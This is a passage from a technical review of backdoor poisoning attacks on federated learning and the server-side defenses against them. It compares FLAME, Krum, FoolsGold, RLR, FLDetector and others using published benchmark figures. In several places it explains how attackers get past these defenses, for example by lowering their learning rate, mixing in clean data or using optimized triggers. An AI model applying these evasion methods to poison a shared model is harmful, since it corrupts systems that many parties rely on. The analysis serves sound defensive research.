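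1. **Clustering.** The server measures the cosine distance between every pair of client models and looks for one dense group that contains more than half of them. It rejects all models outside the group. Decoys are less of a problem than for Auror because FLAME doesn't have to sort the rejected models into groups.
2. **Clipping.** The server finds the median length S of all the client updates, including the rejected ones. It shortens any accepted update that is longer than S.
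3. **Noise.** The server averages the accepted updates and adds random Gaussian noise to every weight of the new model. The noise has a standard deviation of λS, where λ is 0.001 for images and text and 0.01 for network traffic.

Clustering and clipping reduce the noise needed. In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which lowered main-task accuracy to 54%. With clustering and clipping added, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

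Even with a λ of 0.001, the total length of the noise is greater than that of a typical update, because the CIFAR-10 model had about 2.7 million weights. The length is about √2,700,000 × 0.001 × S, or 1.6S. The model may be able to tolerate this noise because the noise has no consistent direction.

The paper also presents a theorem that enough noise makes the model free of backdoors. The theorem relies on differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can affect the probability of any outcome. Apart from a small extra term, the probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The image experiments used ε = 3,705, which allows a factor with about 1,600 digits. At that setting the theorem rules out almost nothing, so the evidence for FLAME must come from the experiments.

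### How the four methods compare

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues reimplemented the older defenses and ran them against constrain-and-scale, the attack that keeps a poisoned model close to honest ones. Each cell gives the ASR, then main-task accuracy. (Accuracy on Reddit is low because predicting the next word is hard. It was only 22.7% with no attack.)

| Defense | Reddit posts | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
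|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 22.6% | 81.9%, 89.8% | 100%, 100% |
| Krum | 100%, 9.6% | 100%, 56.7% | 100%, 84.0% |
| Auror | 100%, 22.5% | 100%, 26.1% | 100%, 96.6% |
| FoolsGold | 0%, 22.5% | 100%, 52.3% | 100%, 99.2% |
| FLAME | 0%, 22.3% | 0%, 91.9% | 0%, 99.8% |

FoolsGold worked only on Reddit, where each client was one user and the data naturally varied. It failed on CIFAR-10, where each client had a random set of images, according to the paper. The paper calls the network traffic non-IID, but the experimenters divided recordings from each type of device among clients. Those clients may have had quite similar data, which would explain why FoolsGold failed there too.

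Krum failed on all three datasets, and every model it accepted was malicious, as in the example with five numbers. Krum needs honest updates to be similar. Assigning CIFAR-10 images to clients at random should have made them similar, but an attacker that imitates honest updates can still submit the most central one. The models that Auror rejected were all honest.

Most of the models that FLAME's filter rejected were honest, about 76% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on Reddit. The FLAME paper reports "true positive rates" of 23.8% and 22.2%, but its formula gives the share of rejected models that were malicious. A true positive rate is usually the share of malicious models that a filter catches.

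In another test, malicious clients each poisoned a different share of their data to close the gap between their models and the honest ones. They made up 40% of the clients, but their models were about two-thirds of those the filter accepted. The ASR was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with the complete defense, which adds clipping and noise.

FLAME needs more than half of the clients in each round to be honest. In tests where 25% to 60% of clients were malicious, it worked when fewer than half were malicious, accepted every model at exactly half, and kept mostly malicious models above half. An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about 14% of rounds will have at least five malicious clients.

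### FLAME when clients differ and the attacker learns slowly

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) tested FLAME under harder conditions. It divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with Dirichlet α = 0.2, and ten clients took part in each round. One attacker trained a fixed-patch backdoor at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05. Here the true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that FLAME rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates it rejected.

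| Attacker's learning rate | ASR | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.0% | 0% | 44.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 1.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.04 | 90.8% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 0.055 | 13.0% | 100% | 33.6% |

FLAME always caught the attacker when the attacker's learning rate was slightly higher than the honest clients'. When the attacker's rate was a fifth of theirs, FLAME never caught it and rejected 44% of the honest updates.

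Suppose honest clients have such different data that their updates are perpendicular to one another, each with length 1. Any two of their models are then √2, or about 1.41, apart. If the attacker makes an update of length 0.2 that is perpendicular to all of these, its model is √(1 + 0.04), or about 1.02, from each honest one. The attacker's model is closer to every honest model than the honest models are to one another, so a search for a dense group will tend to include it. Clipping does not help because the attacker's update is already short.

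FLAME seems to have rejected as many clients as it could in every round. With ten clients, the main group must have at least six members, so FLAME can reject at most four. If the attacker took part in every round, there were nine honest clients, and a false positive rate of 44% means that FLAME rejected about four of them. At the highest learning rate, it rejected the attacker and about three honest clients, and the rates in the other two rows also give a total of about four. When FLAME missed the attacker, it raised the attacker's weight from one-tenth to about one-sixth.

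FLAME did better on uneven data in its original tests. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found that the filter missed malicious models when client data differed strongly, but the attack success rate (ASR) of constrain-and-scale remained 0%. They measured this in one round near the end of training. An attacker who can return in many rounds has more time to build up a backdoor, so the two results may not conflict. In Li and Dai's test, changing only the attacker's learning rate moved the ASR from 13% to 91%, so an ASR for FLAME is not very informative without the attacker's settings.

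Rejecting honest clients causes harm even when the attack fails. If a filter rejects the same clients repeatedly, the model learns little from their data and may work badly for similar clients. Rejecting different clients each round is less harmful but still wastes data. This harm isn't inevitable. When Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues ran FLAME on network traffic with only honest clients, training needed on average fewer than two more rounds than it did without FLAME to reach nearly the same accuracy.

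### Estimating what data each client has

Some defenses analyze the likely cause of an unusual update before rejecting it. DeepSight, a 2022 method, estimates how varied each client's training labels were. A classifier's output layer has one neuron per label, and training on a label changes that label's neuron more than the others. A client with examples from ten classes should change all ten neurons, while a client that trains mostly towards one label should change that label's neuron far more than the rest.

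According to Li and Dai, DeepSight measures the size of these changes and how far each client's predictions have moved from the global model's. It combines the two measures with cosine similarity to group clients that seem to have similar data. It then labels each update as suspicious or benign, keeps the groups with enough benign updates, and limits the length of the updates it accepts. DeepSight is fairer to unusual clients than Krum because it can keep a small group if its members appear to have varied data.

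The 2023 survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that DeepSight kept the attack success rate at 0% with up to 45% of clients malicious, and changed main-task accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points. But DeepSight assumes that malicious clients have less varied training data than honest ones. In Fung and colleagues' experiments, each honest client had images of only one digit, so an attacker with a few poisoned examples among ordinary images of all ten digits would have looked more varied than any honest client. Any attacker can weaken the signal DeepSight relies on by mixing in enough clean data, although this may also slow the model's learning of the backdoor.

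*BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the labels more directly, using each client's update to infer which classes the client has enough examples of. It records a 1 or 0 for each class, then puts clients with similar data into groups of about equal size. Every client belongs to several groups, so no single group determines how much the server trusts it. Within each group, the server compares the updates and uses voting to decide which ones to trust. It carries the trust scores over from round to round and uses them to weight the average.

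In the example with five numbers, an update of 6 looks suspicious because the other honest clients have different data. If three more clients had the same unusual classes and sent updates of 5, 6 and 7, BoBa could group the four clients together, and the original 6 would look normal. If no other client had those classes, BoBa would still have no suitable updates to compare it with.

Wang, Shi and colleagues report an ASR below 0.1% across their attacks and settings, with high main-task accuracy. If other researchers can reproduce this result, it is much better than FLAME's in the slow-attacker test, but BoBa still depends on several conditions:

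- **The differences are mainly in labels.** BoBa is designed for clients with different classes and amounts of data. Two hospitals may have the same diagnoses but different scanners, and a list of classes would not explain why their updates differ.
- **There are few clients.** The method is meant for organizations, usually no more than about a hundred of them. Trust scores that carry over are also less useful if most clients take part only once.
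- **The server has some data.** BoBa assumes a small auxiliary dataset for validation, so it does not fully escape the problem of finding clean data.
- **The estimates are reliable.** An attacker controls the update from which the server infers its classes. It could try to join a group where its backdoor would be hard to notice, or place several of its clients in the same small group. If four of six clients in a group were malicious, the honest ones would look like the exceptions. Membership in several groups reduces this risk but does not remove it.

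### Two meanings of "designed for non-IID data"

The 2023 survey concludes that most existing defenses are designed for non-IID data, but Wang, Shi and colleagues write that most are designed for IID data. The two claims seem to be about different things. The survey's labels match the data used in the methods' experiments, while Wang, Shi and colleagues describe what the methods need to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

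| Method | Client data according to the survey | What the reasoning needs |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | IID | Honest updates are close together |
| Auror | IID | Most changes to each important parameter are honest and similar |
| FoolsGold | Non-IID | Honest updates differ, and malicious ones look alike |
| FLAME | Non-IID | More than half of the models are honest and form a dense group |
| DeepSight | Non-IID | Honest clients have more varied training labels than malicious ones |

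FLAME's experiments included non-IID data, so the survey's label, "designed for non-IID data", is reasonable. But FLAME's filter works best when honest clients' models are similar, which is why it rejected so many honest clients at α = 0.2. FoolsGold needs honest clients to differ. Using the same label for both defenses hides the fact that making clients more alike should help FLAME's filter and hurt FoolsGold.

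Descriptions of data distributions can conflict even within a single paper. The FLAME paper describes its image data as highly IID in one passage and non-IID in another. It also describes a competing defense, Adaptive Federated Averaging, both as assuming non-IID data and as unable to handle it.

### Why the server cannot easily check

Experimenters know how uneven the client data are because they chose α or q, but a server has only the updates, and the same updates can have opposite explanations. Suppose six of ten updates are nearly identical and the other four all differ. The six could come from honest clients with similar data and the four from attackers with different backdoors, or the six could come from colluding attackers and the four from honest clients with varied data. FLAME would keep the six and FoolsGold would give most of the weight to the four, but the ten updates alone are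 not enough to determine which defense is right.

Observing more rounds would give the server more information, but attackers can also change their behaviour. Random sampling further complicates comparisons between updates, because clients train on different batches each time. Fung and colleagues point out that similar updates need not come from similar datasets, and that an honest client's update may point in an unusual direction in any one round. A reliable upper limit on the number of malicious clients would rule out some explanations. If the server knew that at most three of the ten clients were malicious, it could conclude that the six identical updates did not all come from colluders. But the server cannot infer this limit from the updates.

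The server could ask clients how many examples they have of each class. This would reveal private information, since a hospital's class counts might show how many patients have a particular disease. Malicious clients could also lie about their counts.

Even a server with clean data can mistake honest clients for attackers. Fung and colleagues tested RONI (Reject on Negative Influence), which rejects an update if it makes the model worse on a validation set. Their validation set had 10,000 digits from all ten classes, and their clients were ten honest ones with one digit each and five attackers who labelled 1s as 7s. Every client except the honest one with the 1s received a negative score in every round, so RONI would have rejected nine of the ten honest clients along with the attackers. An update from a client that has only 4s makes the model worse at the other digits, and the score doesn't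 show whether an attack or unusual data caused this.

An operator may have some idea, from outside the training process, of how similar the clients' data are. Identical sensors in one factory probably produce similar data, whereas people typing on their own phones probably do not. This can help the operator choose between FLAME and FoolsGold, but the data may change later, and an attacker does not have to behave as either defense expects.

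## Defenses matched to one kind of backdoor

A defense can also fail because the attack doesn't leave the evidence the defense looks for. In their 2023 survey, Nguyen and colleagues call most countermeasures "attack-driven" because these defenses stop only well-known attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defenses can get around them. The survey suggests this is partly because researchers designed them from observations and assumptions rather than from a thorough understanding of how attacks work.

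The table lists five traces that defenses look for, with one backdoor that leaves each trace and one that does not.

| Trace | Defense | Leaves the trace | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually long updates | Norm clipping, weak differential privacy | Model replacement in one round | Fixed patch built up over many rounds |
| Extreme values in single parameters | Median, trimmed mean | Model replacement in one round | Fixed patch built up over many rounds |
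| Changes whose sign few clients share | Robust learning rate (RLR) | Fixed patch planted by a few clients | IBA's trigger, which partly works on an honest model |
| Updates that earlier ones do not predict | FLDetector | Updates the attacker makes up afresh each round | Fixed patch planted by the same training every round |
| A trigger that a defender can reconstruct | FLIP | Fixed patch | Semantic backdoor, such as green cars |

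### The BackFed tests

BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, runs many defenses against the same attacks. For CIFAR-10, they first trained ResNet-18, an image network, for 2,000 rounds without attackers, until it classified 74% of test images correctly. Each defense then ran for 300 attack-free rounds so that the model could adjust to it, followed by 300 rounds under attack. As described earlier, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, ten clients were drawn per round, α was 0.5 and the server had no clean data.

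In the multi-shot tests, malicious clients put the trigger into 20 of every 64 training images and attacked whenever the server selected them. In the single-shot tests, they attacked in one round with enlarged updates. The table shows the ASR for a fixed patch. The handwritten characters come from 3,550 writers, each of whom is a client, and the server selected 30 clients per round.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, multi-shot | CIFAR-10, single-shot | Characters, multi-shot | Characters, single-shot |
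|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, trimmed mean stopped the single-shot attack but failed against the multi-shot one, while Krum did the reverse. A correctly run experiment with only one of these attacks could therefore lead a researcher to call either defense a success or a failure.

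Dao and colleagues list robustness to different degrees of uneven client data among their criteria. But they report the defense results on CIFAR-10 only at α = 0.5, so it is unclear whether more uneven data would change the ranking. They also use a smaller network for the character dataset than for CIFAR-10. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that a network's design affects how well a trigger survives training. If so, some of the differences in results between the two datasets may come from the network.

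### Large updates

Norm clipping limits the length of each client update to M:

Δ̄ᵢ = Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖ / M)

With M = 3, the server leaves an update of length 2 unchanged and shrinks one of length 60 to length 3. Clipping therefore removes the advantage of enlarging an update, which explains why it reduced the single-shot ASR to almost zero in BackFed. Against the multi-shot attack, clipping helped only a little on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the characters.

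Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) make the best case for clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 chosen people as 1s. The attacker knew the clipping limit M on update size, trained a backdoor within a smaller limit, and enlarged its update to exactly M.

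With one attacker in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. For comparison, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. The limit of 5 worked when the server also added a little Gaussian noise to every parameter. This combination is called weak differential privacy because it uses the tools of differential privacy with too little noise for a useful privacy guarantee. The amount of noise is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance and a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, there is about six times as much noise as if it is the standard deviation.

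This attacker took part in every round, so the result shows that clipping can stop some repeated attacks as well as single-shot ones. One likely reason clipping failed in BackFed is that the backdoor was of a different kind. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled sevens from the chosen writers, so honest training worked against the attack, whereas no honest client in BackFed has pictures with the attacker's patch.

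*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) tested clipping against a pattern trigger. The attackers put a small plus sign on pictures of sandals and labelled them as sneakers. The server added noise and clipped updates to a length of 4, even though honest updates had a length of about 6. The attack success rate was still 100%. The paper concludes that pattern triggers are more powerful than semantic ones in federated learning, because the attacker doesn't have to enlarge its updates.

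Lian and colleagues got a similar result in a 2026 experiment. They chose clipping and noise settings that lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, and a backdoor with a fixed pattern still had an attack success rate of 71%.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, attacks became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, even without a defense. BackFed assumes 10%. That may be realistic for a group of 100 organizations or devices, but in a system with ten million phones it would mean a million compromised phones. Clipping could therefore be enough for a large phone network but far too weak for a small federation. Sun and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing the clipping threshold M, and they acknowledge that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better than the one they tested.

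Clipping must also be adapted for secure aggregation, because the server has no access to individual updates and so cannot measure them. Each client would have to prove cryptographically that its update is short enough. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers were still working on efficient ways to do this.

### Extreme values in single parameters

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the client updates. The trimmed mean drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

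Suppose nine honest clients submit updates of −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for a parameter, which average to zero. A tenth client, the attacker, wants to increase the parameter. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 0.3 | Result if the attacker sends 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |
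| Trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker gains nothing by sending 3 instead of 0.3, as intended. But when the attacker sends an ordinary value, both move further in its direction than the average does. Although the movement is small, a multi-shot attacker can push the same way each time it takes part.

This fits the BackFed results for trimmed mean, which almost eliminated the single-shot backdoor on both datasets but allowed an ASR above 80% in the multi-shot tests. The median was less consistent. It halved the single-shot attack's success on CIFAR-10 and reduced the multi-shot ASR on the character dataset from 65% to 26%.

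Trimmed mean's multi-shot ASR was also higher than FedAvg's, but this may have nothing to do with trimming. Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1 for every defense that has one, and they do not list which defenses these are. In a separate test with FedAvg, they found that a higher rate helps a backdoor grow faster during the attack and makes it fade faster afterwards. The CIFAR-10 results show the same contrast between defenses:

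| Defense | Peak ASR | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.5% | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 59.4% | 127 |
| Median | 90.9% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.6% | 20 |
| FoolsGold | 99.6% | 30 |

Only FedAvg and norm clipping seem to have used the lower learning rate. If so, some of the differences in the table could come from the learning rate rather than the defense, and it isn't safe to conclude that trimmed mean is worse than no defense. Trimmed mean's results under the two attacks are still comparable with each other, so its reversal still holds.

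Krum's reversal is harder to interpret. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum chooses an enlarged malicious update because such updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other. But multiplying two updates by ten also multiplies the distance between them by ten. With ten clients and an allowance for two attackers, Krum scores an update by its distance to the six closest others, so this explanation would require several almost identical malicious updates.

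That could have happened, because the paper describes a single-shot attack as one in which all malicious clients participate in a single round. On CIFAR-10 there were ten malicious clients, and each round had ten participants, so Krum would have had no honest update to choose if all ten had taken part. The number that took part was presumably smaller, but the paper does not give it. On the character dataset there was no reversal, and Krum kept the ASR below 1% in both tests.

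Taking the median has a cost even without an attack. If only two of ten clients have pictures of frogs, a parameter that matters only for frogs may receive eight values near zero and two large ones. The average keeps some of that information, while the median ignores it. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers, FedAvg reached an accuracy of 74.8%, trimmed mean 70.8% and the median 54.1%. (They list these figures under the handwritten characters, but they may belong to CIFAR-10, where their starting model had an accuracy of 74.0%.)

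### Disagreement about the sign

The robust learning rate (RLR), the defense proposed by Ozdayi and colleagues, lets clients vote on the direction of each parameter's change. A positive change counts as +1 and a negative one as −1. For parameter j, the server uses this learning rate:

ηⱼ = η if |Σᵢ sgn(Δᵢⱼ)| ≥ θ, and −η otherwise

If the votes mostly agree, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise, it applies that change with the sign reversed. The idea is that a backdoor needs some changes that honest clients have no reason to make, so a few attackers cannot reach the threshold θ by themselves.

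In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ozdayi and colleagues, all 40 clients took part in every round, four of them were malicious, and the threshold θ was 8. If a parameter does not matter for the main task, each honest client's sign is like a coin toss. Even if all four attackers vote to increase that parameter, the sum of the signs reaches 8 in either direction in only about 34% of rounds. In the other 66%, the server reverses the change, which tends to weaken the backdoor.

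In experiments by Ozdayi and colleagues, RLR lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 9%, close to the 7% of an unattacked model, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. On the sandals, the ASR was 0% with RLR and 100% with the median, FoolsGold or plain averaging. Both datasets were IID in these tests. They also report good results on digits grouped by writer.

However, RLR doesn't distinguish an attack from ordinary disagreement. In the same example with 40 honest clients and no attacker, the vote falls short about 73% of the time, so the server reverses most changes to that parameter. This is harmless if the parameter doesn't matter, but honest clients may also disagree about important parameters late in training or when their data are very different. The paper's convergence proof assumes that each vote falls short less than 25% of the time, which excludes such cases.

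Ozdayi and colleagues noticed that RLR slows training. They suggest training without it and switching it on when the model has nearly converged or when the operator suspects an attack.

BackFed reports a much larger loss of accuracy. Without an attack, RLR reached only 27.9% accuracy when trained from scratch, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg. RLR's average ASR on CIFAR-10 covers the last 30 rounds of the attack, while its peak ASR covers the whole run.

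| Attack | Average ASR | Peak ASR | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 11.3% | 100% | 97 |
| Split pattern | 23.4% | 100% | 10 |
| Edge-case | 2.8% | 100% | 133 |
| A3FL | 64.5% | 100% | 28 |
| IBA | 60.8% | 100% | 68 |

Every attack reached an ASR of 100% at some point, despite the average of 11.3%. The edge-case backdoor averaged 2.8% at the end of the attack but was above 50% in 133 of the later rounds. This may have happened because the model was close to breaking down. If a model gives almost every picture the same label, the ASR will be near 100% when that label is the attacker's and near 0% otherwise. Whatever the cause, these figures are not good evidence that RLR protects a CIFAR-10 model.

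RLR did much better on the handwritten characters. The average ASR was 0.3% or less for the fixed patch, the split pattern, the edge-case backdoor and A3FL, and the peak ASR was equally low. IBA still had an ASR of 74%, probably because part of its effect needs no malicious update, so RLR has nothing to reverse for that part.

### Unpredictable updates

*FLDetector* (2022) presents a defense for systems with many malicious clients. The server keeps each client's past updates and checks whether the next one fits them. *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on a different aggregation rule, describes the calculation as follows:

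1. The server predicts a client's new update from its previous one and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, which indicates how the update should change as training moves on.
2. It measures the distance between the predicted and the actual update. The client's suspicion score is the average of this distance over recent rounds (ten in *FedSECA*).
3. It uses a statistical test to estimate how many groups the scores form. If there is only one, it accepts everybody.
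4. If there are more, it divides the clients into two groups and keeps the group with the lower scores.

A client that makes up a new malicious update every round should be hard to predict and so get a high score. But if a client trains on the same mixture of clean and triggered images each time, its goal is stable, and its updates may be as predictable as an honest client's. The prediction also works best with a recent update from the same client, but when a server draws 10 of 100 clients at random each round, only about one in ten of those drawn also took part in the round before.

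Tests by other researchers have given very different results. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector classified between 69% and 100% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. A defense can reach 70% without distinguishing attackers from honest clients. In one test on STL-10, another image dataset, FLDetector had an accuracy of 70% but flagged every client. The paper's error rates imply that about 70% of the clients were malicious, so flagging all of them gives an accuracy of about 70%.

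*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients and attributes this to non-IID data. This explanation is plausible, but the paper proposes a competing approach, which identifies attackers after training.

In Dao and colleagues' tests on the character dataset, about 10.5% of the updates that FLDetector flagged were malicious (its precision), and it flagged about 21% of the malicious updates (its recall). About a tenth of the clients were malicious, so flagging a random fifth of all clients would have worked about as well.

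On CIFAR-10, FLDetector's precision was exactly 40% and its recall exactly 20% for all five attacks. Five such different attacks are unlikely to be equally easy to detect, so FLDetector probably wasn't responding to the attack. The cause could be a weakness of the method in this setting or an error in the benchmark's implementation. Dao and colleagues' figures don't show much harm to the model, although they write that FLDetector harms it by removing too many honest clients. In rounds without attackers, FLDetector flagged about 5% of clients, and the model had an accuracy of 74.1%.

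### Reconstructing the trigger

FLIP, a 2023 method, has honest clients repair the model during training. As Dao and colleagues describe it, each client searches for a pattern that could serve as a trigger, adds it to some of its own images, keeps the correct labels and trains on the result. If the pattern is similar to the attacker's, the model learns to ignore the real trigger too. The server doesn't need clean data or have to identify the attackers, but malicious clients can skip the extra training.

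FLIP depends on clients searching for a small change that works on every image. A small fixed patch is a good target because it has the same effect on many different pictures. A semantic backdoor adds no pattern, and this search is unlikely to turn a photograph into one of a green car. This prediction is based on how FLIP works, and Dao and colleagues do not include FLIP in their result tables. Training against the patterns that clients find might also help against IBA, because it could correct the weakness in the honest model that IBA exploits.

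The evidence is better for Neural Cleanse, a related method that reconstructs a trigger on the server and then trains the model to ignore it. Lian and colleagues tested it on backdoored CIFAR-10 models using 100 clean images. It lowered the attack success rate to between 12% and 58%, depending on the model and the trigger, and reduced accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean images did not remove the backdoors, and neither did pruning combined with fine-tuning.

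The position of the trigger made a large difference. With four short bars in the four corners of the picture, the ASR after the repair was 35% if every attacker had trained on all four bars and 58% if each had trained on only one. The two attacks had been only seven points apart before the repair. Lian and colleagues do not know why the attack with one bar per attacker survived better. There was no model in which Neural Cleanse removed the complete trigger but left a single bar working, although one might have expected this.

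### What the detection figures hide

BackFed also includes defenses that try to detect malicious updates and remove them before averaging. The table shows the multi-shot ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Fixed patch | Split pattern | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 24.3% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
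| FLDetector | 51.9% | 30.4% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6% | 2.1% | 24.4% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |

BackdoorIndicator, which uses images from outside the model's usual task, has the widest range of results, from apparently useless against fixed patterns to apparently excellent against split ones. Its detection rates suggest that it did well against the split pattern by flagging almost every client. Its recall was 100% and its precision 13.7%. A round with at least one attacker has about 1.5 attackers among its ten clients on average, so flagging every client would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%.

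In rounds without attackers, BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1% of the clients, and the model's accuracy was only 61%. The attack success rate of 2.1% therefore mostly reflects how few updates got through.

Against the fixed patch, BackdoorIndicator had a recall of 67% and a precision of 10.7%. Flagging every client would have given higher precision, so BackdoorIndicator must have rejected honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones. That would explain why the ASR was higher than without a defense. Dao and colleagues warn that their versions of the defenses may contain errors, and a detector that rejects nearly every client could well have a wrong setting, so these figures are weak evidence about BackdoorIndicator as Li and Dai designed it.

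Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, but in every round they gave it the number of malicious updates, which a real server would not know. Multi-Krum removed that many updates, so it could never raise a false alarm in a round without attackers. Dao and colleagues also write that it kept the ASR of the edge-case backdoor below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%.

Multi-Krum's success on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to the character dataset either. It identified about 83% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but on the character dataset it found 26% for the fixed patch and 2% for the edge-case backdoor. Picking clients at random would have found about 10%. DeepSight's recall for the fixed patch was 10% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on the character dataset, where its precision was 58%.

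Dao and colleagues write that detection became nearly random against the two optimized triggers, A3FL and IBA, but Multi-Krum still found 84.5% of the malicious updates from A3FL and 81.8% of those from IBA. BackdoorIndicator reduced A3FL's ASR to 17%, probably by rejecting almost every client. IBA had an ASR of 100% under every defense in the table, including those that removed most of its updates.

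### Split patterns and attackers who take part together

BackFed's split-pattern attack was weak even under FedAvg, so a low ASR under a defense may be only weak evidence that the defense works. Dao and colleagues think the attack suffers because the server picks attackers at random, so the pieces of the pattern rarely arrive together. They report that the attack became stronger and lasted longer when they made all attackers take part in the same rounds.

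Lian and colleagues attribute the attack's reputation mainly to its extra attackers. The original single-shot experiment compared four attackers, who each sent an enlarged update for one piece of the pattern, with one attacker who sent the complete pattern once. Lian and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 and added a group of four attackers who all used the complete pattern. After 100 rounds of honest training, the four attackers with pieces were 8.5 percentage points ahead of the single attacker, and the four who used the complete pattern were 22.8 points ahead. A single attacker who sent the complete pattern four times did nearly as well as the four who used the complete pattern, so most of the benefit came from attacking four times.

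The position of the pieces also matters. Splitting the pattern weakened the CIFAR-10 backdoor by 10 points after 100 honest rounds when the pieces were close together, as in the original design, but strengthened it by 17 points when they were in the four corners.

Splitting the pattern did not help the attackers get past defenses that inspect client updates. The table shows results from Lian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where the same four attackers used either the complete pattern or one piece each. The pieces were close together, and the server chose clients at random.

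| Defense | ASR, complete pattern | ASR, pieces | Malicious updates accepted, complete pattern | Malicious updates accepted, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |

The server always set Multi-Krum to allow for two attackers per round, without using the actual number. With four attackers among 100 clients, it would draw more than two in only about 0.3% of rounds. This supports Dao and colleagues' view that Multi-Krum can work against ordinary patterns on CIFAR-10 if the operator has a good upper limit on the number of attackers.

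FLAME did far better in Lian and colleagues' experiment than in BackFed, rejecting 78% of the malicious updates that used the complete pattern, compared with 11.5% of those with the fixed patch in BackFed. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 100 clients, ten per round and α = 0.5, so neither the dataset nor its division among clients explains the difference. But Lian and colleagues had four attackers instead of ten, with triggers in 5 of every 64 images instead of 20. Their attackers also trained for six passes over the data, while honest clients trained for two. More training tends to produce larger changes to the model, which could make the malicious updates easier to separate. Li and Dai similarly found that FLAME began to catch the attacker when they raised its learning rate.

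Many papers leave out details needed for such comparisons. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers, 11 on defenses and 4 on attacks, that used the split-pattern attack in their experiments. Four of the 15 did not report the number of attackers, and eight did not report whether the server drew them at random or included them in every round. None measured whether the individual pieces of the pattern still worked after the defense. Lian and colleagues also found no test of FLDetector against split patterns, but BackFed contains one, in which FLDetector lowered the ASR from 38% to 30%.

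## Defenses that combine methods or claim to be general

A server could run two defenses together if one catches attacks that the other misses. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for choosing such pairs and claims that the best pairs stop even an attacker who sees every honest update. Three other defenses, CRFL, FedSurrogate and FedBAP, each aim for broad protection with their own method. All four still work only under certain conditions, some of them new.

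### Large and small malicious changes

Fenaux and colleagues describe an attack by one number, δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. They divide defenses into two types:

- Anvil defenses, such as Krum and norm clipping, reject unusual updates or limit their influence. They should stop a backdoor when δ is above some value δ₁.
- Hammer defenses repair the global model by training it further on clean data. They should remove a backdoor when δ is below some value δ₂, because a small change takes little training to undo.

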